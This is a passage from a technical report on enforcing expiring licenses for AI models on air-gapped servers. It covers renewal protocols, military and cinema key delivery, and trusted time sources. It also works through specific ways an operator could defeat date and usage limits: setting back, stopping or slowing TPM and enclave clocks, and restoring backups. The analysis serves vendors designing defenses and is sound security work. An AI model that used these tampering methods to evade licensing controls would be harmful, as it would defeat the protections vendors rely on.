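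Shorter key periods aren't always safer. Barker and Barker warn that where people distribute keys by hand, more frequent changes might increase the risk of exposure, and a few well-controlled deliveries may be more prudent than many careless ones. Short periods can also be counterproductive, they add, if loss of service is the main concern and changing keys is error-prone. Both warnings fit an air-gapped hospital. The device secret D reduces the harm from a leaked monthly key, but it doesn't help a ward whose model has stopped because the August key never arrived.

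### Gemini on customers' own servers

On 22 April 2026, Cirrascale (2026) announced that it would supply Gemini through Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running its cloud software at other sites. According to VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026), the product is a single Google-certified Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. Customers can put it in their own building or in Cirrascale's, with no connection to the internet or to Google. Either Cirrascale or the customer owns the hardware. The product began as a preview, with general availability planned for June or July.

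Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, told VentureBeat that the server uses confidential computing, which means running software inside TEEs. He said the model is held in volatile memory, which loses its contents without power. "As soon as the power is off, the model is gone," Driggers said. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) reports, also from the company, that the model is in memory and not on a hard drive, and that the machine turns itself off if it detects an intrusion.

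After a violation of the confidential computing rules, the server also sets a marker, and the customer has to return the server to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Driggers compared this to a time bomb, though it is triggered by tampering rather than by a date.

To get a new version of Gemini, the customer can briefly connect the server to Google over a private line. For customers who can never allow a connection, Cirrascale removes the server, purges it and replaces it with one that has the new version. The swap would be a good occasion to change every key at once. It also gives the supplier physical control of the old machine, which is better evidence of erasure than a receipt carried out of the building.

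A power cut empties the memory, so the model must then be reloaded from somewhere. The same is true after a server swap, because a replacement server presumably travels with its power off and can't carry the model in its volatile memory. Either the disks contain an encrypted copy, or someone loads the model on site from another source. Driggers may have meant only that no *readable* copy ever reaches a disk, which would fit the start-up described above, with C on the disk and a sealed key in the hardware. But that is an inference, and Driggers did not explain the restart in either report.

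Google's documentation of the connected version gives the idea a little support. The certified server there is also a Dell machine with eight Nvidia GPUs, and its parts list includes a security chip and self-encrypting drives. Six of the server's drives store data for the confidential virtual machines, and their total of about 92 terabytes would leave plenty of room for an encrypted model. However, Google doesn't state what the virtual machines keep on those drives, and the connected server can download models over the network, so its design may differ from the air-gapped one. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* does list model weights, alongside customers' prompts, as things that the confidential virtual machines protect.

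Google describes how software is delivered to its air-gapped platform but not how model keys are handled. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the customer downloads the software on a connected computer, carries it across on a portable drive and compares a checksum. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the platform supports confidential computing on CPUs and GPUs. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google adds AI & partner tools to air-gapped cloud*, reported that Gemini 3.5 Flash was generally available on the platform by 30 October 2026. None of these accounts mentions an expiring key or explains how Gemini restarts after a power cut.

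The answer would matter a lot to a customer. If the server has a sealed key, it can restart by itself, and the supplier's control over it depends on the software's date check, if any. If someone from Cirrascale or Google has to take part in each start, every restart after a power cut is a renewal that the supplier can refuse, and a storm could leave the customer without a model for days. Even then, losing the model at power-off wouldn't amount to an expiry date, because a server with good backup power might run for years before anyone had to ask for the key again.

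## Carrying a renewal across an air gap

At an air-gapped site, somebody has to carry a new license to the machine before the old one expires. Usually, the isolated machine writes a small request file, staff take it to a connected computer, and the vendor replies with a new license, which staff carry back and install.

### What goes into the request

Suppose that the hospital from the earlier example needs license number 5. Its server might write this:

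```
{
  "device":       "7f3a-90c2-c91e",
  "last_serial":  4,
  "random":       "b81f6e02...d94c",
  "reply_key":    "MCowBQ...x8o=",
  "software":     "5e90ab...17c3",
  "tokens_used":  3120000000,
  "signature":    "Jr7cQ2...9w=="
}
```

The machine signs the request with a private key that stays in its security chip. The vendor recorded the matching public key before delivery, so nobody can write a request on a laptop and get a license in the hospital's name. The device field lets the vendor issue the reply for that machine only.

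The last serial number helps expose copies of the machine. If two different requests both follow license 4, either the hospital lost a reply and tried again, or somebody is running a duplicate.

The server keeps the random number until the reply arrives and accepts only a reply that repeats it, so an operator can't install the reply to an earlier request. Restoring a full backup gets around this check because it also restores the old random number, unless the machine stores the number where a restore can't change it. The reply key is a fresh public key that the vendor uses to encrypt the new wrapping key, so the people who carry the reply can't read the wrapping key.

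The software fingerprint, backed by attestation, lets the vendor refuse to renew the license of a machine whose program has been altered or has a known security flaw. The usage figure is for billing. The signature covers it, so staff can't lower the number on the way to the connected computer, but the signature doesn't help if somebody tampered with the counter beforehand.

The random number lets the machine check that the reply is fresh, but this protocol gives the vendor no way to check that the request is fresh. The operator could have made the request in January, altered the software in February and sent the request in December. To rule this out, the vendor needs a single-use challenge like the one in the Weight Custody Manifest, which normally takes a second round trip. The vendor can avoid the extra trip by putting the challenge in license 4 and requiring it in the request for license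 5. That shows only that the machine signed the request after license 4 arrived, so the request could still be almost a full term old.

### Out of the building and back

1. An administrator starts the renewal, and the server writes the request to an approved disk.
2. Somebody responsible for the site's data checks what is about to leave. This is much easier if the request is signed but readable.
3. A member of staff takes the disk to a connected computer and uploads the file.
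4. The vendor checks the signature, the device, the contract, the serial number and the software. It then signs license 5 and encloses the new wrapping key.
5. Staff download the reply, copy it to a clean disk and scan the disk. The license may be only a kilobyte, but the disk could contain anything.
6. A second person approves the disk for use inside.
7. During a maintenance window, the administrator loads the file. The server checks it, compares the random number, and makes sure that the new wrapping key works before it erases the old one.

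The vendor doesn't have to trust the courier with any secret. The courier can lose or delay the files, but any change to them would invalidate a signature. Mistakes are easier to fix at the connected computer than after the reply has been carried into the disconnected network, because a reply for the wrong machine means the customer has to start again. PickNik therefore warns customers to generate the request on the machine that will run its robotics software.

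### Two published procedures

AI vendors have published few details of this exchange. The examples here are ordinary business software, chosen because their makers describe the procedure openly.

The networking company F5 explains how to license its F5 Insight product offline in *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments*. An administrator downloads a telemetry report from the isolated system and takes it out on a USB drive or by another approved method. On the connected machine, a single command sends the report and the customer's license token to F5. F5 returns a signed "license manifest", which the administrator carries in and uploads. The customer repeats this every 30 days, and most disconnected licenses have no grace period.

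The report contains usage figures for assets and features, the period they cover, and some system data. The manifest contains the expiration date, the licensed features and limits, the compliance status, the reporting frequency and the grace period. F5 can therefore presumably change the reporting schedule with any renewal.

F5 signs the manifest with a private key that never has to leave the company, whereas the report has an HMAC, a checksum calculated with a secret that both sides share. The isolated system must have that secret to produce the report, so an operator who extracts it could forge a report. F5 also does not list a random number among the report's contents, though the stated period gives some protection against sending the same report twice.

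VMware Cloud Foundation (VCF) is Broadcom's software for running a private data center. *Automating VCF 9.0 Operations License Registration & Import for Air-Gapped Environments* (Lam, 2025) describes a single round trip for the first license, in which the customer sends Broadcom a registration file and receives a license file. Version 9.1 requires two round trips (Lam, 2026, *VCF 9.1*). Broadcom answers the registration file with a verification file, which the customer loads into the isolated system to produce a confirmation file. Broadcom supplies the license only after it receives the confirmation file. Lam, a Broadcom engineer, calls this a challenge/response process. The extra trip presumably closes the gap described above.

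Later renewals need only one round trip, in which a usage file goes out and a new license comes back. Disconnected sites renew every 180 days, according to VMware's *VCF 9.1 Licensing* (2026). Connected customers used to click a button at the same interval, but their systems now report usage and fetch a new license automatically every 24 hours. Broadcom's *License Expiry Date Discrepancy in VCF 9.0.x after License addition* explains that each renewal adds up to 180 days but cannot extend past the end of the contract, so a license fetched four months before the contract ends lasts only four months.

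Broadcom lets a customer download a new license without a usage file if the usage report isn't due yet, but it recommends always sending the file. If the customer misses a report, Broadcom treats the licenses as expired, and the customer can't start new workloads.

VMware has also created a "License Refresh" role that lets people handle renewals without full administrative rights, and it gives customers programming interfaces for moving license files through their internal networks. Lam's scripts automate nearly every step on both sides of the air gap, but someone still has to carry the disk across. The scripts can also fix a small mismatch in version 9.1, where the isolated system saves the registration file with one extension and Broadcom's website requires another.

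### Sites that let no file out

Some sites accept incoming disks but allow no file to leave, so the machine can't send a request. The vendor then has to choose which information to do without.

Staff can renew a license without carrying anything out of the isolated environment. Broadcom's *VCF 9.1 Licensing* describes how to do this with what the company calls private license files. The customer generates a public and a private key, which it can do on a computer outside the isolated environment, and pastes the public key into Broadcom's website, which produces a matching license file. Staff then carry the keys and the license in. But the customer made the private key and could presumably install it on a second machine too, so the key is better evidence of which customer is using the license than of which computer.

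Broadcom has to approve each customer for this. For approved customers, the software no longer enforces expiry, though the contract still requires them to stop using it when the subscription ends. The software does enforce a maximum version, and customers need an updated license to run anything newer. If an AI vendor copied this arrangement, its software would let customers run the current model indefinitely and would block only newer models that their license doesn't cover.

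A vendor that wants to keep an end date can instead send a dated license each quarter. If it stops sending them, the last one expires. It could also deliver four quarterly licenses at once, which saves three deliveries but gives up its power to refuse renewal for a year. Either way, the machine has to rely on the dates and serial numbers because it has no random number to compare. Microsoft's disconnected containers may already permit something similar, since a connected copy of the container can fetch the license.

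People can also carry codes instead of files. Moren (2022), in *Air-Gapped License Validation Now Available*, described such a system from the licensing company LicenseSpring. The user types a license key and a code from the vendor's website into the isolated program, then enters an activation code and the machine's hardware ID on the website. The website returns a confirmation code, which the user types into the program. Information still leaves the building, on paper or over the telephone, so the site's security officer has to accept a short code where a file isn't allowed.

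The length of a code limits what it can do. With an alphabet of 32 letters and digits, each character carries 5 bits. A common modern signature has 512 bits and would take 103 characters, which few people will type correctly the first time. A vendor can get by with far fewer if it uses a shared secret, as in F5's report:

code = first 60 bits of HMAC(secret, device, random number, new end date)

This is 12 characters long, and a random guess has about one chance in a billion billion of being right. Moren writes that no brute-force technique can crack LicenseSpring's process. But in a design like the one above, an operator who can read the secret from the machine doesn't need to guess, because anyone with the secret can calculate valid renewals. With a full signature, the machine stores nothing that would help a forger.

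Codes in the other direction can carry a little usage data. Three characters are enough to report up to 32,767 million tokens to the nearest million, well above the hospital's limit of 5,000 million. An attestation statement, with its certificates, is far too long to read aloud.

The remaining option is a licensing authority inside the customer's network. The vendor authorizes one server to license, say, 20 machines for a year, and the server issues short-term licenses to them. VCF 9.1 has such a server, which can also issue licenses that each work on only one machine. Broadcom's *Licensing VCF Operations 9.1 in Disconnected (Offline) Environments* calls the management system that contains it the "ongoing licensing authority" and warns customers not to remove that system after initial licensing. Broadcom normally still requires periodic usage reports from it. At a site that allows no data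 out, an AI vendor would not receive those reports and would have to rely on the server to enforce the license limits.

If the license server goes down, existing licenses remain active but renewals fail, according to Broadcom's *Impact and Monitoring of VCF Operations 9.1 and License Server Downtime*. Broadcom's *Unable to assign a license to the vCenter Server from VCF Operations* describes a worse failure. The license server was a virtual machine on a host whose license had expired. The host could not start the license server, and nobody could renew the host's license without it. Broadcom's fix is to run a license server on a temporary host, set up on separate hardware under a 60-day evaluation period. An AI vendor should keep its licensing server off any machine that needs a license from that server.

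| Method | What leaves the site | What the vendor stops learning |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply files | Identity, software fingerprint, usage | Events between renewals |
| Licenses sent one way | Nothing | Usage, changes to the software, whether the machine still exists |
| Typed codes | A few dozen characters | Detailed usage, attestation of the software |
| Authority inside the network | A periodic total, or nothing | Which machines run the model, and when |

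### How armed forces deliver keys

Armed forces have long delivered secret keys by hand, each valid for a fixed period, so the logistics can work. The U.S. Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) classifies every key as reserve, effective or superseded. A ship can carry next month's keys in its safe, but nobody may use them until they take effect.

Some keys come on a tape in a protective canister, and the user takes out one segment at a time. Two printed letters describe the contents. "AA" means 31 keys, one copy of each, each lasting a day, so a canister covers a month. By the same code, "TC" would mean twelve monthly keys, which would match the twelve wrapping keys an AI vendor might release over a year. Under instructions for an older device, the SPENDEX-40, reproduced by Crypto Museum, staff had to leave the tape in its canister until shortly before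 use and then return the canister to a custodian.

The military puts a lot of labor into managing and delivering keys. The Navy sends its key managers on a 15-day course, audits each account every 24 months, and requires a self-assessment twice a year. In the Army, an account with top secret material has a primary manager and three alternates, according to the U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020). Staff must destroy unencrypted copies of electronic keys within 12 hours after a new key replaces them. A dedicated courier service makes scheduled deliveries. A hospital would more likely give the job to an already busy system administrator.

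The Army also wraps keys for transport, under transfer keys that last a quarter or a year. If a remote unit has two key-loading devices whose transfer keys expire on different dates, the supporting account can deliver the new key over a secure link, so the unit doesn't have to send the devices back for replacement. An AI customer with two servers could stagger their expiry dates in the same way, so that a late renewal would stop only one of them.

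By 2020 the Army had moved from physical delivery to generating and distributing keys mainly by electronic means, and the manual describes network delivery as faster and less risky. The Army's practice is also a weaker precedent for enforcement than for delivery, because an old radio key, unlike an old model key, is of little use once everyone else has changed theirs, and misusing keys can lead to prosecution.

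Managers of the Navy's key-management computers must re-encrypt the local database by hand at least every 92 days, a deadline much like that of a 90-day license. Another key needs an update every year, and the Navy strongly encourages units to renew it before a deployment if it would otherwise expire while they are away.

### A calendar for a 90-day license

Suppose the hospital's license runs for 90 days, from 1 January to 31 March 2027. The hospital needs two working days to prepare the request and get permission to take it out. The vendor needs five to check and sign. Microsoft allows itself ten business days to decide on a first application, but a renewal for a known customer should be quicker. Scanning and approving the incoming disk takes three more days. The hospital changes its servers only every second Tuesday, and the last of these before the license expires is 30 March.

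The hospital has to begin by Friday 12 March, ten working days before that Tuesday. The deadline would be 16 March if Good Friday and Easter Monday didn't fall on 26 and 29 March that year. Starting on 12 March leaves no time to replace a lost disk or a faulty license.

A safer plan leaves time for one complete failure. The hospital would have to discover the failure by 12 March, so it would need to attempt the installation on the previous maintenance date, 2 March. Ten working days before that is 16 February.

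| Step | Safe plan | Last possible attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare the request and take it out | 16–17 February | 12–15 March |
| Vendor checks and signs | 18–24 February | 16–22 March |
| Scan and approve the reply | 25 February–1 March | 23–25 March |
| Install | 2 March | 30 March |
| License expires | 31 March | 31 March |

The latest safe day to start work on the next license is therefore 16 February, day 47 of the current license's 90 days.

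Ten working days take 14 calendar days if there are no holidays, and the wait for a maintenance date can add up to 14 more. A site with these delays should allow 28 days for one attempt. Under F5's 30-day interval, it would have to start within two days of receiving the previous license and would have no time for a second attempt. Under VMware's 180-day interval, it could wait until about day 152, or day 124 to leave time for a second attempt.

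If the hospital starts a renewal early, the vendor has to decide when the new term begins. If the 90 days start at installation on 2 March, the hospital loses the last 29 days of the old license and needs about six renewals a year instead of four. The vendor can avoid this by dating the new license from 1 April to 29 June. But the vendor will have signed that license by 24 February, 125 days before the end date. If it decides on 25 February to withdraw the model, it has to wait about four months for a 90-day license to run out.

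## Clock tampering and trusted time without a network

The hospital's license ends on 31 March only if the server's date is correct. A disconnected server can't check the date against an outside source, so it relies on clocks that the customer owns.

### Where the date comes from

A server normally combines three sources to keep time. A small clock chip on the main board, with a coin battery, keeps the date while the power is off. The operating system reads that chip at start-up and then counts forward with the processor's timestamp counter. This counter increases billions of times a second and measures elapsed time, but contains no date. Many organizations also run a time server, which sends the correct time to their other computers using the standard Network Time Protocol (NTP).

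A customer who owns the machine controls its time sources. An administrator can change the clock chip with one command or remove its battery. The operating system can overwrite the processor's time counter, and a hypervisor can shift or rescale the value that an ordinary virtual machine reads from it. A connected site can get the time from the vendor, as Google's connected Gemini server does, but at an air-gapped site the customer also controls the time server.

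Running the license check in a trusted execution environment (TEE) doesn't by itself prevent clock tampering. The TEE protects the program's memory, but the usual sources for the date are outside it.

### Four ways to gain time

An operator who wants more than 90 days from a 90-day license can tamper with time in four ways:

| Tampering | Example | What the operator gains |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the clock back | The date goes from 1 April to 1 January | Another 90 days, repeatedly |
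| Stopping the clock | The date stays at 30 March while the model keeps working | No expiry at all |
| Slowing the clock | The clock runs at 90 percent of its true speed | 10 extra days |
| Restoring an old saved state | A full copy of the machine from January replaces the current one | A machine with no record of February or March |

Restoring an old state does little if the clock is still right, because the restored machine will read the April date and not run. It becomes useful when the clock is also set to a false date, because the restore removes the evidence that would contradict that date.

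The common defense is to save the latest date the program has seen:

```
if now < latest_seen:   refuse to run
otherwise:              latest_seen = now
```

Comparing the clock with the last saved date catches an administrator who sets the clock back. It doesn't catch a stopped or slowed clock, because the date never goes backward. It also misses a restored backup if the saved date was on the same disk, so vendors look for storage that a restore can't overwrite.

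An operator can also exploit the time when the machine is off. If the operator starts the server each morning with the clock set just after the last saved date, the nights don't count toward the license. As long as the clock runs at the right speed during the day, a 90-day license then lasts for 2,160 hours of running time. A server that runs eight hours a day would get 270 calendar days.

The check can also lock out honest customers. When the coin battery dies, many computers start with a date years in the past, which looks like tampering. An administrator who types 2037 instead of 2027 causes a worse problem, because the program may save that date and reject every correct date afterward. The vendor therefore needs a way to send a signed correction.

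A false date causes the operator some problems. Security certificates appear invalid, log entries have the wrong times, and a hospital can't put March dates on documents it writes in June. But the operator can limit most of these problems to the one virtual machine that runs the model. The license check could compare its clock with the dates in the hospital's documents, but few hospitals would let it read them.

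### Intel's discontinued clock

Intel once sold a fairly good solution to this problem. Its Software Guard Extensions (SGX) are a TEE that protects part of a single program, called an enclave. Cen and Zhang's *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel® Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* describes a time service for enclaves on machines that couldn't reach a remote time server. One intended use was enforcing expiry dates in film and music licenses.

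The time came from a battery-backed clock in a separate security engine, outside the operating system's control. The service returned the number of seconds since a reference point rather than a calendar date. A license program could store this reading at installation and measure the license period from it. If the stored reading were 5,000,000, a 90-day license (7,776,000 seconds) would end when the reading passed 12,776,000, whatever date the operating system showed.

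Each reading came with an identifier that changed if somebody reset the clock, for instance by replacing the battery. After a reset, the program could no longer tell how much time had passed, so Cen and Zhang advised developers not to trust the calculated duration. An air-gapped customer would then probably have to ask for a new license.

Intel deprecated the function in 2020. According to Intel's *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces*, the company removed the underlying services from all Linux platforms, and an enclave on a Linux server could not get trusted time through SGX. Intel notes that some cloud providers use a remote or central time source instead. It also states that server hardware lacks the enclave that supplied the service. The function would therefore have been of little use for a large model on a server even before Intel deprecated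 it.

In *T3E* (2023), Hamidy, Philippaerts and Joosen found no official reason for the removal. They suggest it may have been related to driver licensing, or to SGX's move toward servers, which use a different management engine.

Before the removal, Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aurora*, had proposed putting a clock service in the computer's firmware, where the operating system can't alter it. They assumed that the firmware came from a trusted manufacturer and that nobody attacked the hardware devices. A vendor can't safely make the second assumption when the customer has the machine and can open it.

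### A security chip that runs slow

Many servers have a TPM, a small security chip that some licenses already use to identify a machine. *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the standard from the industry group TCG, specifies a TPM clock that counts in milliseconds. Software can move the clock forward to make up for hours when the chip had no power, but can't move it back unless somebody clears the chip for a new owner.

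A vendor can attach a rule to a key in the TPM so that the chip blocks its use once the TPM's clock passes a limit. Clearing the chip resets the clock to zero, but it also destroys the old owner's keys. If the wrapping key is one of them, an operator who clears the chip to reset the clock also loses the key needed to unlock the model.

The weak point is the clock's speed. TCG allows its normal rate to be wrong by up to 15 percent and lets software adjust the rate by about as much. Somebody with the owner's or platform's authorization secret, which a customer would normally have, may be able to combine the two and make the clock run up to 32.5 percent slow. In one real day it then advances only 0.675 days, so a 90-day license lasts

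90 ÷ (1 − 0.325) ≈ 133 days

This estimate is slightly pessimistic because TCG gets its figure by multiplying 1.15 by 1.15, which describes a fast clock more accurately than a slow one. Two reductions of 15 percent leave the clock at 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72 percent of its true speed, so the license lasts about 125 days. Under either calculation, the customer gains at least a month.

A vendor could allow for that by issuing 60-day licenses and expecting some to last 90. Power cuts are harder to handle. The chip may save its clock to permanent memory as rarely as once every 70 minutes, and after an unexpected loss of power it continues from the last saved value. TCG warns that an adversary can exploit this to "effectively stop the passage of time", so that a key never expires.

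As a warning, the chip clears a flag named Safe after an improper shutdown and sets it again only when it has saved a new clock value. If the license program waits until the flag is set, the operator can't keep reusing the same hour. An honest hospital might then have to wait up to 70 minutes for its model after a power cut, which is unpleasant but probably tolerable if it has a second server.

Waiting for the flag doesn't account for the time when the machine was off. Ordinary software has to add those hours, and the customer controls that software. For machines that nobody manages, TCG suggests limiting restarts too, for example by allowing access for 20 minutes or two reboots. A license could allow 90 days on the chip's clock or 30 restarts, whichever came first, though a site with an unreliable power supply might use up its restarts before the 90 days are up.

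The chip is more dependable after a key has expired. Its clock never goes backward under the same owner, so an operator who gets hold of the machine after expiry can't bring the key back. But a disgruntled administrator with the right authorization can push the clock years ahead and end every license at once, and the same rule prevents anyone from setting it back under that owner.

T3E connects a TPM clock to an SGX enclave. The enclave gets the real date once, from an outside authority during setup, and then adds the time that the TPM reports in signed messages. A vendor could supply the starting date at delivery, so this step would work on an air-gapped network.

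The operator can still hold back the TPM's messages on their way to the enclave. T3E therefore lets the program use each reading only a limited number of times, after which the program stops until a new reading arrives. Hamidy and colleagues measured average delays of 30 to about 400 milliseconds per reading on three machines, so a program can't request a new one at every step.

Choosing the limit is difficult for a program that needs precise time, because its rate of work varies. It is easier for an expiring license, which can tolerate some error. If each reading allows 20,000 tokens, an operator who blocks the first message dated after the deadline gets at most 20,000 more tokens. But T3E relies on the TPM's own speed and power supply, so if somebody slows the TPM's clock by a third, its messages will be properly signed but have the wrong time.

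### Three machines that check one another

Other researchers have tried to build a trustworthy clock from several machines. An SGX program can measure short intervals with the processor's counter, but the operating system keeps interrupting it to let other programs run. *Triad* (Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer, 2023) reports a longest uninterrupted stretch of about 1.58 seconds, even on a system tuned to interrupt less. The program can detect an interruption but can't tell how long it lasted.

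Triad runs three enclaves on a local network. Each enclave keeps its own time and marks it as unreliable after an interruption. It then requests the time from the other two and continues from their response. If the system has interrupted all three at once, the enclave requests the time from an outside authority that the attacker is assumed not to control. In a 500-second test, Fernandez and colleagues recorded only one such request.

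When a neighbor answers, the enclave adopts the neighbor's time if it is later than the enclave's own. Otherwise, the enclave moves its own time forward by the smallest possible step. Time therefore never goes backward, but the whole group follows its fastest clock.

The original program was not public, so Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, wrote their own version and attacked it. They ran three nodes and the time authority on one server. Without an attack, the clocks drifted by around 110 parts per million, and one drifted by 210 in another run. This is well above the 15 parts per million that NTP permits, but it hardly matters for a license. Over a year, even without any correction, the error is

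31,536,000 seconds × 0.000110 ≈ 3,469 seconds

or about 58 minutes. At 210 parts per million it is still under two hours. A vendor that wants to be generous can add a day to the license and forget about honest drift. Deliberate slowing of a TPM clock by 32.5 percent is about 3,000 times as large.

The attacks on Triad also caused far larger clock errors than the natural drift. The researchers made one node's clock lose 91 milliseconds every second by delaying selected messages from the time authority. At that rate, a 90-day license would last 99 days. The node kept issuing timestamps with no loss of availability.

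They could also make a node gain 113 milliseconds per second. Because the other nodes adopted later times, one compromised node pulled two honest ones forward, and an honest node that has jumped ahead can pass the error on. For a bank or an auction, this might be the more alarming result. A licensed customer has little reason to speed up its clock, since its 90-day license would expire after 81 days, but a saboteur might have one, as with the TPM.

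A slowed node catches up by taking the time from a correct neighbor, but it does this only after an interruption. In tests with frequent interruptions, the slowed node never fell more than about 150 milliseconds behind. An operator who controls the operating system can prevent the interruptions, and the node's clock then keeps falling behind. A customer that wants extra time therefore has to tamper only with the machine that checks the license.

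*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) changed the rule so that neighbors check each other's clocks but never adjust them. An enclave can give out the time only while its clock agrees with the outside authority and enough of its neighbors, and the neighbors have to confirm the agreement. In the experiments, each enclave had to repeat the check at least every 1.5 seconds or so, even if nothing had interrupted it, so an operator can't avoid the check by leaving the enclave undisturbed.

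Untampered clocks stayed within about 0.3 parts per million of the correct rate, or about ten seconds a year. When the researchers attacked one of three nodes, they could shift its time by at most 130 microseconds from the reference without detection, and the node was available only 60 percent of the time. When its clock ran fast, the attacked node failed its checks and stopped issuing timestamps.

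### The counter inside a virtual machine

SGX protects individual programs, whereas a large language model is more likely to run in a protected virtual machine, as Gemini does on customers' servers. Intel's version is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP, which has an optional feature called SecureTSC. TDX and SecureTSC both protect the timestamp counter from the hypervisor. Bettinger and colleagues explain that if a hypervisor shifts the counter under TDX, the processor detects the change and reports an error when the virtual machine tries to resume. With SecureTSC, a hypervisor can change its own counter, but the protected machine's counter keeps rising steadily.

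This deals with most tampering while the model is running. Suppose the program starts with a correct date and the counter ticks 2.9 billion times a second, as on the server in the Triad tests. The program can then stop the model after 90 days by counting a little over 22 quadrillion ticks. Resetting any other clock doesn't affect the count.

The protection doesn't last through a restart. The feature descriptions in the Triad study cover a counter but not the calendar date, and a counter can't show how long the server was off. After a power cut, the virtual machine again needs a date from outside, and the customer can supply a false one. The program can save its last date in encrypted storage and resume from there, but then any time the server spends switched off, such as overnight, doesn't count toward the time limit.

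A vendor could require a new signed date at every restart. If someone can phone the vendor and type in a code, this might take half an hour. At a site that allows no information out, the vendor might have to send someone each time.

### When the customer owns the time authority

Triad and TriHaRd both assume that a trusted outside source provides the time. Fernandez and colleagues name NTPsec and Roughtime as possible sources. Both protect time messages against forgery, but the machine still has to receive those messages from a server that the vendor trusts. If the hospital runs its own Roughtime server, a valid signature shows only that the hospital's server sent that time.

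TriHaRd also assumes that the attacker controls fewer than half of the machines, so a group of three can tolerate one dishonest machine. If the hospital's management decides to keep using the model past its license, all three machines and the time authority may be an hour, or a year, behind. Their clocks will still agree, so the checks won't detect the error.

The design still protects against a single employee with access to one server, who can't easily slow its clock if other people manage the rest. A government might put the machines in different ministries, or a supplier might host one of them at its own secure site on the same closed network. The vendor then relies on the administrators not colluding. That may be a reasonable assumption when one employee is trying to steal a model, but much less so when a whole organization objects to the vendor withdrawing it.

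Alternatively, the vendor can supply the authority as a small sealed device with its own battery, clock and signing key. The protected program would accept time only from that device and would limit the use of each reading, as in T3E, to deal with delayed messages. The customer could still try to open the device, so the vendor has to pay for good tamper protection. Cinemas have used something similar for years.

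### Expiring keys in cinemas

Digital cinema is probably the closest large precedent for date-limited decryption keys. Cinepedia, a reference on the technology, puts the number of screens worldwide at about 150,000. A film arrives encrypted, and its keys come separately in a Key Delivery Message. *ST 430-1* (2017), a standard from the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers (SMPTE), defines the message's format. The message also carries usage rights, including the first and last moments at which the cinema may play the film.

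In a cinema, a protected unit called the media block decrypts the film. It has its own battery-backed clock, which the manufacturer sets at the factory. The cinema can set the server's ordinary clock to any time, but the media block checks the key against its own clock. It doesn't need to contact the studio before each showing.

The cinema can adjust the protected clock by at most six minutes in either direction per calendar year. That is enough to correct ordinary drift and keep several auditoriums in sync, but too little to fit in another showing after the key expires. If an AI server had the same rule, a customer could extend a 90-day license by six minutes, compared with over a month with a slowed TPM clock.

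DTS's *SMS-2K-1 Digital Cinema Server Maintenance Manual* tells technicians to replace the clock battery after 50,000 operating hours, or about five years, and to install the new one within five minutes of removing the old one. On an air-gapped AI server, a technician who took too long could leave the customer waiting for the vendor to reset the clock. Clock rules also work only if the equipment enforces them. One cinema technician described an old server that still played encrypted films years after its clock battery had gone flat.

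Studios can demand this hardware because they control what cinemas most want to show. According to Cinepedia, the six major Hollywood studios jointly own the security specification, which they publish as DCI's *Digital Cinema System Specification* (2018). The studios trust a small number of equipment manufacturers rather than every cinema. An AI vendor that certifies particular servers for its models, as Google does for Gemini, could in principle require a protected clock too. Server manufacturers would have to add the clock, and a customer with GPUs from another supplier might have to buy new machines.

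Expiry is also easier to enforce in cinemas, because a film loses much of its commercial value after its first weeks and a cinema that plays it late has to sell tickets in public. A hospital or ministry could use an expired model privately for years. Still, the clock solves the same problem in both cases, and it keeps running through power cuts, unlike the TPM and the protected processor counter.

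### Satellite time and signed dates

GPS satellites broadcast the time, and a receiver can pick it up without sending anything out. This suits a site that allows information in but not out, and it is a good way to keep an honest customer's clock right. But the receiver needs an antenna with a view of the sky, and a secure computer room may be underground or shielded against radio signals. GPS is also weak evidence against a dishonest customer, who controls the antenna cable and could connect a device that produces a false signal.

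Renewals can also supply a trusted date. Once the hospital installs a license with a signed issue date of 24 February, the program can reject any clock reading before that date. A signed software update can supply a date in the same way. This requires almost nothing extra and limits how far back an operator can set the clock.

A signed date shows only that the present is no earlier than that date. If an operator stops the clock at 30 March and brings in no new files, the program has no evidence that April has begun. A vendor that withdraws a model by withholding renewals also stops sending the signed dates that would expose a false clock.

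The hospital's request can also report its machine's time to the vendor. TCG's signed statements include the TPM's clock reading and, sometimes in disguised form, counts of how often the machine has restarted. Suppose 90 days have passed on the vendor's calendar since the last request, but the TPM's clock has advanced only 61. Either the machine was off for 29 days or somebody slowed the clock. If the restart counts haven't changed, the machine was never switched off, and the vendor can ask for an explanation before it signs the next license, though this works only if the customer still wants one.

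## Licenses that count use, and defenses against replaying old ones

A vendor can avoid many of the problems with clocks by limiting work instead of time. The license grants an allowance, and the machine subtracts from it until nothing is left. The hospital's sample license already has such a limit, 5 billion tokens, in addition to its end date. Setting the server's clock back to January doesn't add any tokens. But the machine has to store the remaining allowance, and an operator may be able to reset it.

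### Petrie's license for AI chips

Much of the published work on usage limits is about governments controlling chips. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, proposed that AI chips should need an operating license that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically, so that a smuggled chip would soon stop working. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) turned the idea into a minimal design that a chipmaker could deliver as an update to a chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls it.

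Petrie's license is a small signed file with a device ID, a license number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. Once the chip has checked that its firmware is genuine, it goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a license in its permanent memory.
2. It checks the license much as the hospital's server would. The device ID has to match, the number has to be higher than any used before, and the regulator's signature has to be valid. The allowance also has to make sense, so a negative number fails.
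3. If a license passes, the chip records its number as used and adds the allowance to a meter. If none passes, the chip requests a new one and refuses to compute.
4. It lowers the meter as it works. At zero, it halts and returns to the first step.

The example license allows 10^15 cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles a second, it lasts

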